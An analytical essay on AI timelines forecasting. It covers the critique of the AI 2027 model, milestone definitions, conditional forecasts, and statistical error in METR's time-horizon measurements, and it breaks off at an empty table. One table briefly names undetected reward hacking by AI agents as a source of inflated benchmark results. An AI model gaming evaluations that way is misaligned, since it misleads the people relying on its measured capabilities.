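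## Stating assumptions so that others can test them

Cotra and Kwa each wrote down a number for labour's weight in research, so readers can easily see that they disagree. An assumption is open to debate when it has a name, a value with a range, the evidence for that value, and an account of what would change it. Lifland and colleagues came close to this with coding uplift. They gave Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 and lower bound of 1.04, and listed the evidence: METR's trial of developers, a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4, and a colleague's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. A reader who distrusts staff surveys can discount the survey and work out a different forecast.

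Uplift is a parameter, and better measurements can narrow the range of plausible values for it. Assumptions about the shape of a curve are harder to test because several shapes can fit the same past data and diverge only later. Definitions of milestones are choices, so measurements can't show that they are wrong, though a definition can be vague or useless.

| Assumption | Kind | Value | Evidence | What would change it |
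|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up software engineers now | Parameter | 2 times, and at least about 1.04 | A trial, a staff survey, a colleague's estimate | A trial with current systems that developers don't avoid |
| Whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last | Shape | Each needs about 8% less than the one before | Arguments about very long tasks, and rough personal estimates | Reliable measurements of horizons of weeks and months |
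| What counts as automating coding | Definition | The company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI | None, since it is a choice | Agreement on a more useful wording |

A modeller can partly turn a question about the shape of a growth curve into one about the value of a parameter. The AI Futures Project does this with a factor, d, that multiplies the progress needed for each successive doubling of the time horizon. If d is 1, growth is exponential, and if d is below 1, growth is faster than exponential. People can then argue about the value of d, although changing d produces only one family of curves.

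### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder. The simpler of its two versions started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling every 4.5 months. It gave 45% of the weight to a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and it added a speed-up from AI's help with research. In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project published its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that December.

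titotal's main target was the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

As n grows without limit, the total approaches T / (1 − r), which is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever its starting value and even if AI doesn't help with research. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Under the formula, a system that starts at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity.

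The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but the curve also makes the target matter surprisingly little. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, 80 times the 1.5 months that Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought would be enough. With steady doublings, those targets are 73 and 45 months away, a gap of 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they are 37 and 29 months away, a gap of eight months.

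titotal also saw no reason for a horizon to become infinite at all. Part of this disagreement was about definitions. The authors' argument for an infinite horizon depends on measuring a task by how long people take over it. If the horizon instead measured intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, some tasks would always be out of reach. On the authors' definition the argument is good, but it shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

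Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. To check the curve, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings are before working out what the estimates would imply for the model. The estimates implied a d of about 0.93 between horizons of hours and weeks, and about 0.7 between weeks and years, so Lifland concluded that a constant d is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. titotal was therefore right that the authors hadn't justified the curve they published. The authors still have a reasonable case for giving some weight to acceleration, and they now think 45% was too little.

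The next complaint was that the model gave no uncertainty for two inputs, the starting horizon of exactly 15 minutes and the reduction of exactly 10% per doubling. The authors said that a range on the starting horizon would have little effect, and they were right. Under steady growth, a twofold error moves the date by one doubling, or 4.5 months. Under the accelerating curve, it doesn't change the date when the horizon becomes infinite, as titotal's own argument shows. The 10% figure matters more. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%, so leaving out this range hid about five years of uncertainty. Lifland's first revision of the model gave the figure a range.

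titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past, and it didn't. It implied that in earlier years AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI. The cause was a bug. The model had to interpolate between a research speed-up of 1.1 in 2025 and one of 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The code took the geometric mean of the two as the halfway value, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The intended formula can never fall below 1, however far back it goes.

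Fixing this bug alone delayed the median forecast date for a superhuman coder by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, but the AI Futures Project attributes much of that improvement to luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication. Finding the bug was titotal's clearest success, and titotal could do it without any view about the future of AI, by running somebody else's code backwards in time.

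Even a good fit would not have confirmed the forecast. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 measurements. Both fit about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The second curve is outside the family that d describes, so no value of d could produce it. The authors agreed with this point and said they relied more on their conceptual arguments than on the data. Someone who rejects those arguments therefore has little reason to accept the dates.

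Two other complaints were about presentation. The more complex version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen after looking at the fit. The forecasters had listed these dates, as titotal later acknowledged, and have since made the adjustment clearer. A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trajectory also didn't come from the model, and had its own bug. The forecasters apologised but thought titotal exaggerated the harm, because new data would have looked even more favourable to short timelines when compared with the model's central path. They may be right, but readers who compared new AI systems with the graph were not testing the model.

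The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, the corrections, including a few of the authors' own, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors replaced the model that December. They later preferred coding uplift to time horizons, partly because of strong disagreement about whether horizon growth accelerates.

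titotal's broader conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The authors answered that people have to decide anyway, for example whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. I think this defence works for a model whose flaws are visible, which the original model's mostly weren't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for sharing code and letting the authors respond before publication. Publishing the original code had made the critique possible, but few readers will use code so thoroughly. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal by another outside reader, recalls setting the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange the curve was.

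### How definitions move the dates

The definition of a milestone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation partly by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But they describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person. Under the looser description, automating the remaining professions could easily take decades. Under the stricter one, machines could already do every task in every job, so 69 years is a very long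 time for deployment to take, and some of the gap probably reflects how people respond to the wording. Even with a fixed definition, the framing of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

Some milestones are too vague to test. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the phrase precisely enough to make the prediction testable, and put the probability of it coming true at around 6%. Redwood also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions. Because the definition was Redwood's, Anthropic could still say it had meant something else. It is better for forecasters to define their own milestones.

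A forecast also needs to define its summary statistic, such as a median or a most likely year. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median or with the new model's output at median parameters. Some had also assumed that the default settings on the model's website were Kokotajlo's, but they were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, but by less than the headlines implied.

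A model's output at median parameters can also differ from the median of its outputs. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. If both stages take their median of 2 years, the project takes 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is 7 years.

Specialists also get confused. Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 after *AI 2027* was published, but the project's records date the change to February 2025, two months before publication. A footnote by Sarma and colleagues describes a shift from about 2027 to about 2030, apparently the same comparison that the newspapers made. The forecasters themselves have sometimes been unclear. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario showed what its authors thought "most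 likely", and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

### Changing one input, then two

Changing one parameter at a time in the uplift model of Lifland and colleagues is easy, but changing two together reveals more of the uncertainty. If u is today's uplift, D is the doubling time of u − 1 in months, and an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20, then the wait in months is

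D × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

For today's uplift, we can use 1.2 (the top of the range from METR's trial, which METR thought was too low), Kokotajlo's 2, and the staff survey's 4. For the doubling time, we can use 5 months, the 3.5 months that the forecasters derived from the surveys, and 7 months as a slower case.

| Doubling time | Uplift now 1.2 | Uplift now 2 | Uplift now 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 months | 15 months | 9 months |
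| 5 months | 33 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 46 months | 30 months | 19 months |

From the middle of the table, changing only today's uplift gives a range of 13 to 33 months, and changing only the doubling time gives 15 to 30. Changing both gives 9 to 46. Varying one parameter at a time misses the corners of the table, so it understates the full range.

To find out which parameter matters more, we can split the variance of the output. If all nine cells are equally likely, the standard deviation is about 11 months. Today's uplift accounts for 59% of the variance (the variance of the column averages), the doubling time for 36% (the variance of the row averages), and their interaction for the remaining 5%. Learning today's uplift exactly would reduce the standard deviation to about 7 months on average, while learning the doubling time would reduce it to about 9, so a forecaster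 who could pay for only one study should measure uplift.

These shares depend on the ranges. If the modeller were sure that uplift is between 1.7 and 2.5, with 2 in the middle, uplift's share would drop to about 13%. A parameter with no range gets a share of zero however much it affects the result, which is why titotal's complaint about the 10% figure was important.

The calculation also assumes that the parameters are independent, but they probably aren't. Both of the faster values come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, so if the staff exaggerate, both may be wrong. If the lowest uplift always goes with the slowest doubling, and the highest with the fastest, only the cells with 46, 21 and 9 months remain, and the standard deviation rises to about 15 months.

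### Conditional forecasts and opposed forecasters

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. Suppose Ana thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments don't intervene and a 20% chance if they do. She also thinks there is a 25% chance they will intervene, so her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Ben's overall forecast is also 50%, but he thinks intervention would make no difference. An official deciding whether to intervene needs to know about this disagreement, which the overall forecasts don't show.

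Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had the same problem. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They now all forecast what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible. The training delay they added to the model also lets them estimate the effect of policies that limit compute.

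Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions about investment, strategy and diplomacy for the same reason. However, nobody can score a forecast that is conditional on a policy if the policy is never adopted. Conditional probabilities can also mislead readers about causes. If governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing unusually fast, the milestone could arrive earlier in the worlds where they intervene, even if intervention delays it in each of them.

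Conditional forecasts can also help opponents find what they really disagree about. Suppose Carla gives a milestone a 60% chance and Dev gives it 10%. They ask each other about an earlier event, such as AI doubling the pace of research at a leading company by next year:

| | Chance of the earlier event | Milestone if it happens | Milestone if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
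| Dev | 10% | 55% | 5% | 10% |

Their forecasts are 50 points apart now, but they expect the gap to shrink to 15 points whether or not the earlier event happens. Whether it happens is therefore a good crux, a question whose answer would remove most of a disagreement. If Dev's forecast would stay near 10% either way, they should look for another crux.

In practice, such agreement is hard to reach. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and experts in the relevant fields deliberated together for months. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk at the end, and take this as a sign that skill at short-range forecasting may not transfer to transformative events. But the result doesn't show which group was wrong, so it is better evidence that discussion alone doesn't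 produce agreement when people start from different views of the world and few of the questions that divide them will be answered soon.

### How much outside checking there is

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues found few independent compute-based models, which are usually built by single teams or individuals. Independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models' results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. The review contrasts this with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades.

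titotal did all of these things for one model, so the finding isn't true of every model, but the case mostly supports it. The checking depended on a volunteer working in spare time, about two months after publication, when the project's website had already had almost a million visitors. The errors that outsiders find can be large, too. The AI Futures Project reports that correcting some key parameters in Davidson's takeoff model moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

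Counting models would also overstate the number of independent opinions. Kwa borrowed some parameter ranges from other models, so agreement between METR and the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never read each other's work.

The comparison with weather forecasting is fair as a point about institutions, but it could suggest too simple a remedy. Weather forecasters start from well-understood physics and find out every day whether they were right. If ten more teams forecast the arrival of superintelligence, they would still have no past arrivals to learn from. Sarma and colleagues recognise this difficulty and think the field is closer to early climate projection or pandemic planning.

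Macroeconomics is the more useful comparison. Economists have many competing models and frequent data, but most of them failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. Forecasters can likewise check within months what a model of AI progress predicts about growth in horizons, uplift and revenue, but the event people care about most would be a break from the past. Outside reviewers will therefore probably catch bugs, missing ranges and bad arguments, but they can't make up for the lack of past cases.

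Sarma and colleagues propose independent replications, competing models with different structures, and "red teams" that look for ways a forecast could fail. They also suggest a public comparison of the parameter values in the leading models, which would be the easiest of these to produce. In April 2025, such a comparison would have shown that one of the most influential numbers in the *AI 2027* model was exactly 10%, with no range.

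## Error bars on a single measurement

The *AI 2027* model started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, but that figure was a measurement and, like all measurements, had an error. The easiest error to calculate is the one on a benchmark score. Suppose an AI agent attempts 160 tasks once each and solves 96 of them, or 60%. Another 160 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, perhaps 57% or 64%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones, and the aim is to estimate the agent's average score over the whole supply.

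The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that average. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured success rate and n is the number of tasks. In the example it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 160), or 3.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 7.6 points, so it runs from about 52% to 68%. Halving its width would take 640 tasks.

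Running each task several times also reduces the error, but only the part that comes from luck on each attempt, not the part that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Six attempts per question reduce the standard error by a third, but even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only 42%. The gain on METR's tasks is probably smaller, because an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

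### Families of similar tasks

The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent, which is often false. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, contains the same problems in many languages, and a system that fails a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. If tasks come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

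√(1 + (m − 1) × r).

With families of four and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √2.5, or 1.58. The interval in the example widens from ±7.6 points to ±12, as if the benchmark had 64 independent tasks.

Real families differ in size and correlation, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated from the observed results. For every pair of tasks in the same family, the method multiplies one task's deviation from the average score by the other's, and adds the products to the variance. A pair usually increases the standard error if the agent passes both tasks or fails both. With Anthropic's models, this correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test, by 1.9 on MGSM and by 3 on DROP, where many questions share a passage.

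Published error bars are often too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only 57% to 76% of the time.

Question wording adds an error that none of these formulas include. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven small open models eight sets of questions in the original wording and many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave systematically higher or lower scores than the rewordings, by up to 15 points. Adding more questions in the same style would not fix this. Jo and Wilson suggest averaging over rewordings instead. Stronger systems may be less sensitive, but they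 also found the bias in GPT-4.1.

### Comparing systems on the same tasks

Suppose a second agent attempts the same 160 tasks and solves 108, or 67.5%. If we treat the two scores as separate measurements, the standard error of the difference is √(3.9² + 3.7²), or 5.4 points. The 7.5-point lead has an interval from −3 to +18 points, so the second agent might be no better than the first.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. Suppose both solved 88 tasks, neither solved 44, only the second agent solved 20, and only the first solved 8. If we score each task as +1, 0 or −1, depending on which agent did better, the standard error of the average falls to 3.3 points and the interval is +1 to +14. Pairing helps whenever systems tend to fail the same tasks, which they usually do. But the differences can also be correlated within task families. If that correlation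 were 0.5 in families of four, the interval would be almost as wide as it was without pairing.

Ranking many systems also requires a correction for the number of comparisons. Six equally good systems form 15 pairs, and if we test each pair at the 95% level, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one pair will appear to differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons.

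### Small test sets

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. An average of many independent results follows that curve closely, but an average of a few results may not, particularly near 0% or 100%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that contained the leading systems' horizons in 2025. For an agent that solves 13 of 14 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of 79% to 106%. For one that solves all 14, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean we know the agent never fails.

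An exact interval avoids both absurdities. It includes every true success rate that has at least a 2.5% chance of producing a result at least as extreme as the observed one. An agent with a true rate of 77% solves all 14 of 14 tasks about 2.6% of the time, so the interval for a perfect score runs from 77% to 100%. For 13 out of 14, it runs from 66% to 99.8%. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. When tasks come in families, the number of families matters more than the number of tasks, so 160 tasks in eight families can also be a small test set.

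### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

Because a time horizon comes from a fitted curve, the standard error formula for an average doesn't apply to it. METR uses a bootstrap, which estimates error by drawing new datasets from the existing one and repeating the analysis on each. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary benchmark scores, but makes an exception when the sampling or the estimate is complicated, as both are in METR's measurement.

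METR draws at three levels, separately for each AI system:

1. It draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the suite, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some families come up several times, and on average about 29 don't come up at all.
2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task, it draws from the system's recorded attempts.

It then recalculates the family weights, fits the logistic curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the confidence interval.

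The width of the interval depends heavily on the level at which observations are treated as independent. With six attempts at each of 228 tasks, a 60% success rate would have an interval of plus or minus 2.6 points if all 1,368 attempts were independent. If each task family counted as a single observation, the interval would be plus or minus 11 points. The hierarchical bootstrap uses the data to estimate where the width falls between these extremes.

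The interval is lopsided for the strongest systems. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which is 2.3 times the lower limit of 5.3 hours, but the upper limit of 66 hours is 5.5 times the estimate. Some of the redrawn datasets contain very few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. Adding long tasks to the suite makes this less likely. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

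### The curve-fitting error of March 2026

A bootstrap repeats the same analysis on every resampled dataset, so it also repeats any mistake in that analysis. METR corrected one such mistake on 3 March 2026. Alexander Barry's research note on the shared slope, which METR published that month, describes the mistake and tests how much several other choices in the analysis affect the horizons.

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values. In METR's software the penalty grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak system, the effect tends to be the reverse. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

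### Why success on short tasks lowers the horizon

Barry also changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the curve has only two parameters, so the results on short tasks affect its shape on long ones. If a system succeeds on 98% of one-minute tasks and 70% of four-hour tasks, its odds of success fall from 49 to 2.3 between the two lengths. A logistic curve through both points has a slope of 0.56 and reaches 50% at about 18 hours. If success on the one-minute tasks rises to 99.9% and success on the four-hour tasks stays the same, the odds fall from 999 to 2.3, so the slope doubles to 1.1. The steeper curve reaches 50% at less than 9 hours. The 80% horizon, however, rises from 91 minutes to 147, because 80% lies between the two points and the curve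 is now higher there.

Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks for reasons that have little to do with task length. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so it flattens the whole curve to give a few odd failures more probability. METR (2026) had already described a similar problem at the other end of the curve, in a January note on the metric's limitations: a system that improves on tasks near its 20% horizon can get a lower 80% horizon. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR had wanted a method that was easy to understand.

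Besides the shared slope, Barry tried about ten alternatives. One gave even the easiest task a 0.5% chance of failure. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or averaged the results on tasks of similar length. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues for a much larger correction in the opposite direction at 80%. It claims that METR's figures describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and that accounting for unusually hard ones would shorten the 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Barry's results make this doubtful for METR's own tasks. One of the alternatives fits a local trend directly to the success rates, so it includes both hard and easy tasks. It puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 67 minutes,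 close to the 70 minutes from METR's method.

### Public tasks and noisy human times

About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Contamination, where a system has seen test material during training, would explain such a fall, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry noted that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general, which are what RE-Bench contains. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 86% or 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. A few tasks of a type that suits one system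 can therefore add almost five hours to its horizon.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Averaging four attempts would narrow this to a factor of about 1.6. Where METR estimated a task's length instead of timing it, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so the strongest systems appear to succeed at longer tasks than they do.

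To estimate the size of this bias, Barry used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the data, but anyone can add more. Barry created 200 datasets at each of several levels of added noise, refitted the curves, and found how the horizon changed as noise increased. The fitted relation was

horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(cλ),

where λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, measured by variance, and c is a constant. Setting λ to −1 gives the horizon with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise multiplied the horizon by about 1.57, so removing it should divide the horizon by 1.57, giving 7 hours 38 minutes.

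| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | Over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 50 min |
| Noise in human times removed by SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The SIMEX figures are rough, because the method extrapolates from data with added noise to data with none, which nobody has. The same doubling of the noise left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged in some datasets and raised it by 150% in others. Barry's best guess was that the leading systems' 50% horizons should be cut by about 30% to correct for the noise, but anything from no cut to a 60% cut was possible. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

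Almost all of these changes lower the 50% horizon, and the last combination in the table puts it at the bottom of METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry still thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than any choice of analysis.

### Carrying the human times through to the result

METR's bootstrap resamples tasks but treats each task's human time as exact. In a reanalysis published in late November 2026, ErnestScribbler also varied the human times to account for tasks with few successful attempts and tasks with only an estimated time. This widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%.

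The increase is small for such noisy data because independent errors combine by adding their squares. An error 55% as large as all the others combined widens the interval by only 14%. Barry's larger figures are consistent with this because they measure a shift in the estimate, not the width of its interval.

Barry's noise correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it doesn't account for failed human attempts, as Barry noted. ErnestScribbler's allowance for those failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the two effects simply multiply, Opus 4.6's horizon rises to between 10 and 11 hours, not far from METR's original figure. The level of the horizon is therefore quite uncertain, but it isn't clear that METR's figure is too high.

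### Shared errors and independent errors

The reanalysis also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two horizons. If Opus 4.5 has a measured horizon of 5 hours and Opus 4.6 has one of 12, the ratio is 2.4. If all human times are 2.3 times too long, the true horizons are about 2.2 and 5.2 hours, and the ratio is still 2.4. On a logarithmic chart, correcting the error moves the whole line down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling the corrected trend reaches any given horizon about five months later.

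Errors from the choice of tasks are partly shared too, because all systems attempt the same suite. If the long tasks happen to be unusually hard, every strong system's measured horizon is too short. Suppose the error on each of two horizons has a standard deviation of one doubling. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval on the ratio of the horizons would extend by a factor of 6.8 each way. With a correlation of 0.8, it would extend by a factor of only 2.4. Overlapping bars on METR's chart therefore don't mean that two systems are indistinguishable. To compare two systems properly, METR would draw the same tasks for both in each round of the bootstrap and record the ratio of their horizons.

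This protection has limits. Opus 4.6's advantage on RE-Bench affected mainly that model, so it distorts comparisons as well as levels. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR assigned its stronger human testers to the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for an average tester. This error would grow with task length and change the slope of the trend, so the true growth of horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

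### What a bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap can only redraw results that testers already have. If all of an agent's results are 10 points too low for the same reason, every redrawn dataset will be about 10 points too low, and additional attempts will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

| Problem | Usual effect on the measured horizon | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks don't represent the work people care about | Too long for messy work | Test a random sample of real work |
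| Weak elicitation, meaning a set-up that doesn't bring out the system's full ability | Too short | Try several scaffolds and larger budgets |
| Contamination | Too long | Compare private tasks with public ones |
| Undetected reward hacking | Too long | Review successful runs |
| The suite is too easy for the system | No reliable upper limit | Add harder tasks, or report a lower limit |

METR already fixes scaffold problems on practice tasks, reviews suspicious runs, and checks whether each agent had a large enough token budget. These steps reduce the errors but don't measure how much error remains. Contamination is particularly hard to exclude because the topics of the tasks are public, as *How to game the METR plot* notes. A developer could train on similar problems without seeing the tasks, and might not intend to affect the score.

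In the middle of the range, a few undetected false successes can matter as much as sampling error. With 14 tasks between one and four hours long, two false successes raise the success rate on those tasks by 14 points.

### Measuring beyond the longest task

Cotra reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Above about 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, the horizon estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

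An agent that succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, for example, has odds of 9 to 1 at that length. Its 50% horizon is 72 hours if the slope is 1 and 311 hours if the slope is 0.6. Results on the existing tasks can't directly show which figure is right, because both are far longer than the longest task.

It is better to report such a result as a lower limit, together with the range of the test and the raw counts. For Opus 4.6, METR could have said that the horizon was at least 5.3 hours with 97.5% confidence, that the longest tasks took about 30 hours, and that the system solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. The report can also include the central estimate of 12 hours, but it should warn that the upper limit of 66 hours comes from the curve and not from tasks of that length. Anyone who later fits a trend should enter a result beyond the range as a limit, such as "more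 than 16 hours", instead of choosing a number.

Kinniment and colleagues raised the ceiling in November 2026 by adding longer tasks, but there may be a limit to how far this can go. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month of software work is fairly easy to divide and a project of several years almost always should be divided. Few tasks inherently take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. That would put large, divisible projects much lower on the scale than one person's working time does, so METR could not simply add the new numbers to its existing chart.

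## Intervals on a trend and on a forecast

The error in a measured time horizon carries over into any forecast that starts from it, and forecasting adds three more sources of error. The estimated growth rate may be wrong, because it comes from a limited number of systems. Future progress may be unusually fast or slow even if the estimated long-run rate is right. Finally, the trend may change, or the forecaster may have fitted the wrong kind of curve from the start.

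On a logarithmic scale, these errors grow at different speeds. A wrong starting point shifts the whole forecast by a constant amount. The error from a wrong growth rate grows in proportion to time, so it is four times as large after four years as after one. The error from yearly variation grows with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The error from a wrong curve has no fixed pattern, and can be small after one year but very large by the fifth.

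Published intervals usually cover only one or two of these. METR's interval on the doubling time comes from a bootstrap that redraws the tasks but keeps the same set of AI systems. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, resamples the systems instead, 10,000 times. It fits a line to the horizons of leading systems and extends it to estimate when AI will reach horizons of a working week, month or year. Its bands, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reflect uncertainty from the choice of systems but not from METR's choice of tasks.

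| Interval | Measurement | Growth rate | Future variation around the trend | Wrong curve or break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, one system's horizon | Yes, from the choice of tasks | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| METR, doubling time | Yes, from the choice of tasks | Only as far as tasks affect it | No | No |
| *The Customer Is the Builder*, dates | No | Yes, from the choice of systems | No | No |

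### METR's doubling time

In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, using systems released since early 2019. The January 2026 revision gave several estimates, all using systems released up to late 2025. METR had measured 33 systems on its original suite, including 17 that had been the best available. It measured 14 on the revised suite, including 11 of the best. It had to reuse the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

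| Suite | Systems released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
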